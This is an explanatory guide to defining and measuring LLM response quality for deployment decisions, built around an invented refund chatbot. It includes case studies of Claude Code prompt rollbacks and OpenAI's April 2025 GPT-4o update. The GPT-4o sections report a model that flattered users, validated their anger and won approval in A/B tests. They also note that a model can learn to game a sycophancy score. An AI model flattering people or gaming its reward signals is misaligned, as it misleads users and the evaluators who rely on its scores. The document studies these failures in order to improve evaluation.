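# How to define and measure a good LLM response when deciding what to deploy

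## What a quality measure is and what a release decision needs from it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to almost any request. Companies build products on these models, such as support chatbots, coding assistants, and tools that write up a doctor's visit. The same request can get different replies on different days, and most requests have more than one acceptable reply, so running a product once and comparing the output with a specification isn't enough to check it. Evaluation means finding out how good the replies are. It borrows from software testing, statistics, and more recently the social sciences, where researchers have for decades measured things they can't observe directly, such as ideology.

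A quality measure is a procedure that applies the same rules to each response and returns a verdict or a score. A response is whatever the model returns to a user's request, including any action it takes, such as paying out money. The measure a team needs depends on what the team has to decide.

### Four kinds of release decision

When a team launches a feature, it has no earlier version to compare with, so it needs to know whether the responses meet some minimum standard. When it replaces one model with another, the old model's performance is the standard, and both models must be tested on the same requests. A change of prompt (the standing instructions that a product sends to the model with each user's message) also calls for a comparison, but the difference is usually smaller, and the change can make responses worse on tasks it wasn't meant to affect. Rolling back means restoring the earlier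 version after release, typically quickly and on evidence from live use.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt change that the company made in April 2026 and rolled back within four days. The change added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, a coding assistant, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. The company then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one of these evaluations showed a 3% drop. The earlier tests may have been sound, but they did not include the work that the change harmed.

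Anthropic made a different kind of mistake in March, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which is roughly how long the model thinks before it answers. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which seemed like a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The measurements seem to have been right, but Anthropic misjudged how much weight to give quality and speed, which no quality measure can determine.

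OpenAI's rollback of April 2025 had another cause. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's test results had generally looked good and a small group of trial users had liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the evaluations behind the launch decision tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update and began rolling it back three days later.

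### Benchmarks and product evaluations

Suppose a shop runs a refund assistant, a chatbot that reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. (The shop and its figures are invented.) The assistant must follow two rules. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and any refund above $100 goes to an employee. The assistant runs on model A, and the team is considering switching to model B, which has just come out with higher public scores.

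Those public scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can compare general-purpose models. A product evaluation instead tests one product on the job it has to do, with its own prompt, tools, data and application code. hamel.dev's guide *AI Evals* illustrates the difference with an agent that cancels orders. An evaluation of that agent might check that it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to go through before announcing it. A team can learn little about either from a high score on graduate-level science questions.

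Practitioners seem to have reached the same view on their own. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build LLM products. Several consulted leaderboards to narrow the choice of model, but none reported running the big benchmark suites to evaluate a product in use, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the reason is clear. Model B's place on a leaderboard is a reason to try it, but the leaderboard's tasks include no refund requests under this shop's rules.

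A benchmark can mislead even when its subject matches the job. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and an automated grader runs tests on a model's code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes as they would any contribution. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, after METR corrected for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had been merged). They rejected some changes for poor style and others because the code did not fix the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, which a human contributor would normally get,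 and the newest model dates from 2025. METR therefore limits its conclusion to how people read the score: a 60% pass rate on the tests does not mean that maintainers would accept 60% of the work.

Some public scores are also unreliable because the benchmark's tasks are flawed. OpenAI had recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited the tasks and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken, for instance because the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

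*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking four questions about any published score: how old the tasks are relative to the model's training data, how well the tests reject wrong work, who ran them and with what setup and mix of tasks, and what result the same procedure gives on the team's own past work. The last question matters most for a release decision. The refund team can answer it by testing both models on its file of old refund requests.

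### From a loose idea of "good" to a number

The team must define a good answer before anyone can score those answers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a political science framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier to separate four levels, from a vague idea to a number.

| Level | What it is | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | "It handles refunds well" |
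| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | It follows both rules and tells the customer correctly what will happen |
| Measurement instruments | The means of scoring: code, guidelines for graders, a way to add up results | A script that compares the order record with the action taken; written instructions for judging the explanation |
| Measurements | The results | A pass or fail for each response, and the share that pass, for model A and model B |

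The two rules leave open whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and whether the $100 limit applies to the whole order or only to the items being returned. Suppose the shop chooses delivery and the amount it would refund. The returns manager and support staff are best placed to settle such questions, and can do so without programming. Whether the script reads the right date from the database is a separate question for engineers. Wallach and colleagues call these two kinds of question conceptual and operational debates, and want them kept apart partly because hardly anyone outside the technical team can argue with a definition that exists only in code or a grader's instructions. The definition must still change if it proves too expensive to apply, or if it overlooks a failure the team later finds by reading real conversations (error analysis).

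In machine learning, people often go straight from the background concept to the measurement instrument. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose creators gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype and then relied on crowdworkers. The workers had to use their own ideas of what counts, for example when deciding whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

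Product teams do some of this work too. Fourteen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described replacing broad words with more specific ones. One had refined "useful" to "saves money or improves quality", which is more specific, but two graders could still interpret it differently.

Suppose the refund team asks a strong model to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A customer wants her money back for a $60 kettle that arrived 45 days ago. Model A politely declines, while model B apologises warmly and grants the refund, which breaks the team's rules. Model B may well get a 5 and model A a 3, and if enough cases go this way, the team will switch to model B because its rule-breaking replies score higher. The hamel.dev guide warns against ready-made scores for helpfulness or coherence because they measure abstract qualities that may have nothing to do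 with whether the product works.

The refund team must decide which responses to score as well as what counts as "good." *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) offers a template: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. The team wants the share (amount) of good handling (concept) in each model's responses (instances) to the shop's ordinary refund requests (population). If it tested only on messages from people trying to trick the assistant, it would greatly overestimate how often the assistant fails in normal use. The paper acknowledges that its framework gives no guidance on which decisions a measurement should inform, and the team still has to choose how large a share is enough.

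### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same response agree. Reliability is much easier to check, because that takes only a second grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a good rule of thumb for reliability, which is that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a well-made test case.

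Graders can agree in this way and still be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of a system in which several LLM agents work together. The study meant to count the falsehoods the agents asserted, but its LLM grader flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake had to mention the mistake, and the grader counted that as a hallucination (a made-up claim) by the reporting agent. Labels from three capable models reproduced the error when scored in the same way, because the scoring method itself did not match the study's definition of a hallucination. The mismatch affected some of the setups under comparison more than others, so it biased the result rather than just adding noise. This is a particular danger when a team compares two models, because a grader with this flaw will mark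 down the model that more often quotes the customer's mistaken claims back.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into a two-part test. A verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and it should change when an edit changes that quality. A grader that passes everything does perfectly on the first part but fails the second. Chen and colleagues had seven LLM judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With the judges set to a similar level of stability, verdicts held under harmless edits 94.5% of the time, but they changed in only 31.9% of cases where human annotators had established that the edit altered the claim. Overclaiming is subtle, and a grader that only has to compare a delivery date with a 30-day limit should do far better. The refund team can run the same test with little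 effort by taking a correct response, changing "12 days ago" to "42 days ago" in the order record, and checking whether the verdict changes.

Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to examine validity, several of which take no more than an afternoon. A team can check whether the definition covers both of the shop's rules (content validity), whether the score merely follows politeness (discriminant validity), and whether low-scoring conversations lead to more complaints (predictive validity). The answers hold only for the context in which the team checked them. A measure that worked for model A's short replies may fail on model B's long ones, so the hamel.dev guide advises teams to read conversations again after a new feature, a prompt update or a switch of model.

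### The standard and the grader

A quality measure has a standard, which fixes what counts as a good response, and a grader, which applies that standard. The standard can be a reference answer (a known correct response or list of facts), a rubric (a written set of criteria), or simply the grader's own preference. The grader can be code, a person or a model, and this choice is nearly independent of the choice of standard. Teams often say that they "use an LLM judge", which tells readers who does the grading but not how the team defines a good response.

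| Standard | Code as grader | Person as grader | Model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer: "pass this case to an employee" | Compares the logged action with the reference | Decides whether the reply amounts to the same thing | Does the same, at scale |
| Rubric: both rules, plus a clear explanation | Checks the date and the amount, but not the clarity | Works through the criteria | Works through the criteria |
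| Own preference: which reply is better? | Not possible | Picks a favourite | Picks a favourite |

A model can apply any of the three standards. Anthropic's guide lists rubric scoring, evaluation against a reference and pairwise comparison as methods for model graders. Pairwise comparison, in which the grader sees two replies and picks one, is a format rather than a standard, and a team can add a rubric to it. If the instructions state no criteria, the model's own preference becomes the standard, even if nobody intended that.

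Separating the standard from the judge helps most when a score looks wrong. If model B gets a higher helpfulness rating for refunding the late kettle, a stronger judge will probably not fix the score, because the instructions don't include the 30-day rule. If the rubric includes the rule and the judge still passes the refund, the standard is fine and the judge is wrong. The team can find such errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of qualified people.

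One response can also have several graders. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a support agent that handles a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a model with a rubric assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The guide generally recommends using code wherever it can do the job and models where it can't. Following that advice, the refund team would check both of the shop's rules with a script and need a person or a model only to grade what the assistant tells the customer.

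## Why reading outputs by hand cannot settle the decision

Before the refund team writes a script or a rubric, somebody will probably type in a few customer messages and read the replies, which is how most people first judge a model. This is worth doing. Suppose a support agent tries model B and sees a reply that promises the money "today". She knows the shop's bank takes five days because she answers the phone when the money doesn't arrive. Neither of the shop's two rules covers that promise, so a script that checks the date and the amount would pass the response.

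Practitioners often call reading outputs by hand a vibe check. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed product builders, some of whom used vibe checks to get started and to find out what a structured evaluation should cover. Others brought in specialists, such as lawyers to check legal accuracy or testers to look for requests the system couldn't answer reasonably. Readers can notice problems that a test would miss because its author didn't think of them.

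### How people vibe-test models

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about vibe-testing and collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. 82% of respondents had vibe-tested a model, mostly by trying tasks from their own work (74%) or comparing models side by side (65%), and 86% had come across a model that felt much better or worse than they expected from its benchmark scores. Nearly all of them had a technical background, so the survey is a poor guide to ordinary users but probably a fair one to people who build products.

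From these two sources the researchers drew up 18 dimensions on which vibe tests differ. Seven concern what the tester asks:

- the type of task and its complexity
- the real-world setting and the persona or audience in the prompt
- how much the prompt leaves unsaid and how tightly it constrains the answer
- whether it supplies reference material

The other eleven concern how the tester judges the response:

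- the way the tester sets up the comparison
- correctness, clarity and cognitive load (how tiring the response is to follow)
- tone, and fit with the tester's workflow
- friction, meaning how much the model resists what the user wants
- the handling of ambiguity, and consistency across repeated runs
- trustworthiness, and how human the model seems

A team can use the list to see what it has missed when reading outputs by hand. The refund team might find that every message its members typed was polite and complete, with the order number included.

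The researchers then automated a version of vibe-testing for coding problems. An LLM turns a short description of a user into a profile and rewrites a benchmark problem the way that user might ask it. Two models answer the rewritten problem. If only one model's code passes the benchmark's tests, that model wins. Otherwise, LLM judges pick the response that suits the user better. The researchers tested this with four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and four pairs of models.

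The wording of a request could change which model won. When the judges took the beginner's perspective and the problems kept their original wording, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of its comparisons with the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. It won 77% when the problems were rewritten in the beginner's voice, but only 6% when they were neutrally paraphrased, so rewording alone doesn't explain the increase. When the judges took the advanced developer's perspective, rewriting the problems lowered GPT-5.1's win rate from 91% to 58%. Both models solved nearly all the original problems, so the judges were mostly comparing styles. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model tended to explain like a tutor. If the refund team's engineers type terse test messages and judge the replies by their own taste, they could easily pick a different model from the one that suits the shop's customers.

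It is less clear how far to trust the automated version. Six graduate students judged a small sample of the same comparisons. On the original problems, two students agreed with each other 94% of the time, and a student and an LLM judge agreed 89% of the time. On the personalized problems, these figures fell to 40% and 50%, but that part of the sample had only eight items, and some students admitted to skimming the long responses. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The LLM judges' preferences changed when the prompts changed, but nobody has yet shown that human readers' preferences would too.

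### What fifty responses can show

Suppose the refund team reads more carefully, drawing 50 requests at random from last month's file, and finds no failures in model B's responses. If the model really failed on 6% of requests, the chance that all 50 responses were fine would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. Finding no failures is therefore fairly strong evidence against failure rates above 6%, but weak evidence against lower ones, since a model that fails on 2% of requests will get all 50 right more than a third of the time.

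The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* responses without a failure, which is 6% for 50 responses. If the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month (an invented figure), a 6% failure rate would mean 600 bad responses a month. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would have to read 300 responses without finding a failure.

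Now suppose that 45 of the 50 responses are good. The observed share is 90%, but another 50 requests would probably have given a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: it comes from a procedure that captures the true share in 95% of repeated samples. For a small batch of passes and fails, a good choice is the Wilson score interval, which runs from centre − margin to centre + margin, where

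centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the centre is 87.1% and the margin 8.5 points, so the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the shop had decided to launch only above 85%, the team could not tell from this batch whether model B qualifies.

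The more familiar textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is the observed share of good responses plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable for small batches. When all 50 responses are good, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which would mean that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on pass/fail data with 50 examples. A standard *t*-interval, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for Wilson. On data from real evaluations, the gap was smaller (93.7% against 95.8%).

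Comparing two versions takes far more reading. Suppose model A gives a good response to 90% of requests and model B to 92%. The usual formula for the number of responses needed from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size in 80% of experiments. Putting in 0.90 and 0.92 gives about 3,200 responses per version, or 6,400 in all. At two minutes each, they would take about 213 hours to read, which is more than five weeks of full-time work. Running both versions on the same requests can reduce the number, but is unlikely to cut the reading to an afternoon.

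Large differences take far fewer responses to detect. Detecting a fall in the share of good responses from 90% to 80% takes about 200 responses per version, which one person can read in under two working days. With only 50 per version, the share would have to fall to roughly 68% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An afternoon of reading can therefore expose a badly broken version, but a typical change of prompt or model has a smaller effect.

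This assumes a random sample of ordinary requests, which vibe testers rarely have. About half of the people surveyed by Itzhak and colleagues improvise their test prompts, and only a tenth keep a consistent set. A tester who picks fifty messages because they seem interesting can learn how model B fails, but not how often it fails on ordinary requests.

### When qualified readers disagree

The arithmetic also treats every response as plainly good or bad, even though experts sometimes disagree. The best large-scale evidence of this comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for which physicians judged whether responses met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases in which one criterion was applied to one response. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%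 of the cases.

The physicians did agree more often than chance would predict. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. But if two readers on the refund team disagreed as often as the HealthBench physicians, they would disagree about 11 of their 50 responses, and one might count 45 good responses where the other counted 40. The readers should disagree less about dates, but judging whether a refusal is clear and considerate is more like judging the medical questions.

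To find out why the verdicts varied, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each one as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted a statistical model that divides the variance into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others overall |
| Rubric criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
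| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else, including how a particular physician sees a particular case |

The disagreement does not come from a few harsh or lenient graders. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, as the first row shows. Deleting a few bad criteria would not reduce it much either. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

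Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as noise in the physicians' judgment. That seems too strong, because their model has no term for the response itself, so some of the residual must reflect differences in quality between responses. Still, by a rough calculation, disagreement accounts for around 60% of the variance. With two graders per case, it contributes half the split rate, which is about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18.

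No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also don't show whether physicians hold steady but different opinions or would contradict themselves on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Disagreement was highest for responses of middling quality. The researchers measured a response's quality by the share of its verdicts that were favourable. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases when that share was below half, but on only 1.9% when nearly every verdict was favourable. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a response can't have an even mix of verdicts unless physicians disagree or it meets some criteria and not others. The effect was much weaker, but still present, when the researchers calculated quality without the case in question. Two decent versions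 will both handle the easy requests, so the choice of which to release depends largely on borderline responses, where readers are least reliable.

Missing context also made disagreement more likely. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). Where medicine has no settled answer, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Apparently physicians can agree on how a model should handle an open medical question if they know enough about the patient.

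The refund team can act on this by showing its readers the full trace (the messages, tool calls and order record), not just the final reply. Without the delivery date, one reader may assume a refund was late and another that it was on time. The improvement will probably be modest, because the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most splits were one against one, with no majority to show which physician was the exception.

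### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after a fairly thorough review. OpenAI says it put each candidate model through offline evaluations, fixed sets of requests that test things such as maths, coding and personality, and through safety evaluations that could block a launch. Experienced model designers also talked to each candidate in sessions the company called vibe checks. Finally, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, in which it gave some users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between responses and how they used the product.

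The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it.

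*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A version known as HH won the A/B tests. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because its responses did too much to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

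OpenAI's account differs. The company acknowledges earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, testers had named the problem before launch. In both accounts, the company chose to rely on good numbers over a few people's objections.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and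 Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

The users in the A/B test knew what they liked. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 people read about or discussed interpersonal conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its responses higher, by about 9% according to the 2025 preprint of the same title. A test that asks users which response they prefer will reward this behaviour, and adding more users will make the result more precise without correcting it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused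 too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to its testers. They had noticed a real problem that the other checks missed, and without their reading the company would have had no warning. But the testers' warning is easier to credit in hindsight. Lambert (2025) notes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that odd-feeling models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. One case in which the testers were right doesn't show how often such warnings are false alarms. Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, doubts that expert impressions of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about an update's actual risk. She suspects that people's sense of what is appropriate shifts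 as they learn what models can do.

The testers' unease was also hard to weigh because it wasn't based on a defined criterion. Knowing only that a model "felt" slightly off, OpenAI could not tell how many responses were affected, how bad they were, or whether HH was worse than GG. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, OpenAI had at least the beginnings of a systematized concept but no measurement instrument in its launch process. It could have built one, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

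Using even a crude criterion, such as whether the model endorses a plainly bad plan, OpenAI could have measured a failure rate to consider alongside the A/B results. Suppose, for illustration, that GG did this in 4% of relevant conversations and HH in 12%. About 180 responses per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula above. A couple of people could read those in a day or two if they knew what to look for.

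After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and planned an optional pre-release trial for users who want to give feedback.

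By August 2025, OpenAI was scoring its models for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements, and reviewers can compare the figures with the next version's, which they could not do with impressions from reading outputs. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. As with the thumbs-up ratings, a model may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic.

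## Turning observed failures into criteria

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the new GPT-4o, but they had no criterion for measuring it. Error analysis turns such impressions into criteria. Someone who knows the product reads a batch of traces, notes what is wrong with each one, sorts the notes into types of failure and counts how many fall under each type. Each type that matters then becomes a criterion. The method comes from qualitative social research, where researchers call the note-taking open coding and the sorting axial coding.

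### Error analysis step by step

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's hamel.dev guide recommends starting with about 100 varied traces. An AI agent can group traces by content and take a few from each group. The team should also add some at random, because the grouping may miss differences that matter. A product without users needs made-up requests. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* suggests having a model write them, including some with missing or wrong information. It also recommends giving end users, or someone who can speak for them, a central role in judging the results, and warns that teams often skip reading the results because it is laborious.

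The refund team draws 100 of model A's traces from last month, making sure they include late returns, damaged goods, expensive orders and customers who have lost their order number. The returns manager reads the first 30 without help from a model. For each trace she notes the first thing that goes wrong, since one mistake often causes others. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, everything it says about dates will be wrong too. She describes what the customer experienced and leaves the cause for later. She also notes problems the model couldn't have avoided, such as a reply with no tracking link because the assistant has no way to fetch one.

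There is good evidence for writing the first notes without an LLM's help. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, some on their own and some with an LLM's suggestions in view. In the main experiment, the unaided workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When workers could see GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. GPT-4's accuracy score against the human labels (F1, which counts both missed and wrongly added labels) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and a returns manager may be harder to sway than a crowdworker. Still, a team that starts by asking a model for failures may adopt the model's idea of a failure without realizing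 it.

After 30 traces, the manager can let an agent search the other 70 for similar failures, and accept or reject each suggestion. A model can also propose groups for her notes, but she has to check them. The hamel.dev guide warns that a model might group crashes after login with slow logins as "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second is a performance problem.

Suppose 31 of the 100 traces fail (the numbers here are invented). In 14 of them, the first failure is a wrong policy term, such as counting the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery. In 9, the assistant never tells the customer what will happen next. In 5, it fails to refer a refund above $100 to an employee, and in 3 the tone is wrong.

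The team chose the traces for variety, so 31% is not the failure rate for ordinary requests. There may also be more than 5 missed hand-overs, because only the first failure in each trace is counted and the hand-over comes late in a conversation. If the assistant misstates the policy and then pays out $140 by itself, the trace counts only as a policy error. Recording every independent failure would be worth doing here if reviewers have enough time. The counts also don't reflect cost, since one missed hand-over could cost the shop more than all nine missing next steps.

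The manager stops when new traces no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. The guide advises reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing as long as there is something to learn. Even then, the list of failure types may be incomplete, since a failure that affects 1% of requests has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces.

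### From failure types to criteria

Some failures have a simple fix that the team should try before building a test. According to the hamel.dev guide, many teams find that their model doesn't meet preferences they never stated. If the refund assistant's prompt doesn't ask for a next step, the engineers should add that instruction first. The team will still want the criterion to check whether the fix worked and whether model B follows the instruction as well as model A.

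| Failure type | Typical note | Criterion | Suitable grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy term | "Counted the 30 days from purchase" | Everything the reply says about returns matches the written policy | A person or model that has the policy |
| No next step | "She'll have to ring us about the money" | The reply says what happens next, who does it and by when | A person or model |
| Missed hand-over | "Paid out $140 by itself" | If the refund is above $100, the assistant passes the case to an employee and pays nothing | Code |
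| Tone | "Sounds as if we think he broke it" | The reply does not question the customer's honesty | A person or model |

Anthropic's rule of thumb for test cases, that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict, is a good test for criteria too. Suppose the returns manager and a senior support agent each grade 100 responses on the next-step criterion without discussing them. Each passes 80, and they agree on 84. That sounds good, but two people who passed 80% at random would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

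κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so the two graders are only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The support agent and the manager then look at the 16 responses they disagreed on to find which words in the criterion caused the trouble. Each of them passed 80 responses, so the agent alone passed eight of the 16. Perhaps most of those eight end with "We'll be in touch soon", which the manager did not accept as a next step. They add a rule that the reply must give a date or a number of days, include "We'll be in touch soon" as an example of a fail, and regrade the affected responses.

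Anthropic also suggests asking whether the experts could pass the task themselves. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while its tests checked only one location. The refund assistant has a similar problem if nobody has told it that the shop's bank takes five days. Customers still get a bad reply, so the failure belongs in the notes, but the fix is to supply the missing fact rather than change models.

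The team can fix a vague criterion such as "The reply is helpful" in much the same way. It collects replies that staff have called unhelpful and asks what each customer still had to do or find out. One had to phone about the money, another had to give her order number twice, and a third never learned why the shop had refused him. Each of these problems can become a criterion, with an example of a reply that passes and one that fails. If people still call some replies unhelpful after that, either they are expressing a personal preference or the team has not yet described the failure.

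A model can help draft such definitions. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on two broad concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*. Their format, the concept spec, describes a concept using sentence patterns with slots and defines the values each slot can take. A pattern for the refund assistant might be "a reply that [decides] the request and tells the customer [what follows]". The first slot could be "pays", "declines" or "passes on", and the second would need suitable values for each decision.

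The researchers compared specs written from a single prompt with specs from a system of several AI agents that reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts and revised drafts. They also translated a published definition of each concept into the same format. One expert per concept scored the specs from 1 to 5. All three specs for hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. For digital empathy, the single prompt's spec scored 4 for clarity and the multi-agent system's spec scored 1. The multi-agent system therefore did not make the definitions clearer, but it did leave a record of how it had reached them.

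The AI-written specs' main fault was inconsistency. One spec defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics, but its permitted values left out some of them and added migration status, which wasn't in the definition. Another spec reduced emotional support to a search for phrases such as "here for you". The evidence is limited, because both experts were co-authors and nobody tested whether the specs led to better grading. The systems used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and newer models may be more consistent. For now, a model's spec seems useful as a first draft for the returns manager to correct, and she should check whether the definitions match the listed values.

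### Why the criteria keep changing

The returns manager will probably want to change her criteria as she reads more responses. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this criteria drift. (Shankar also co-wrote the hamel.dev guide, so the guide's warnings about drift are not independent support.) The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a prompt and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile the user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

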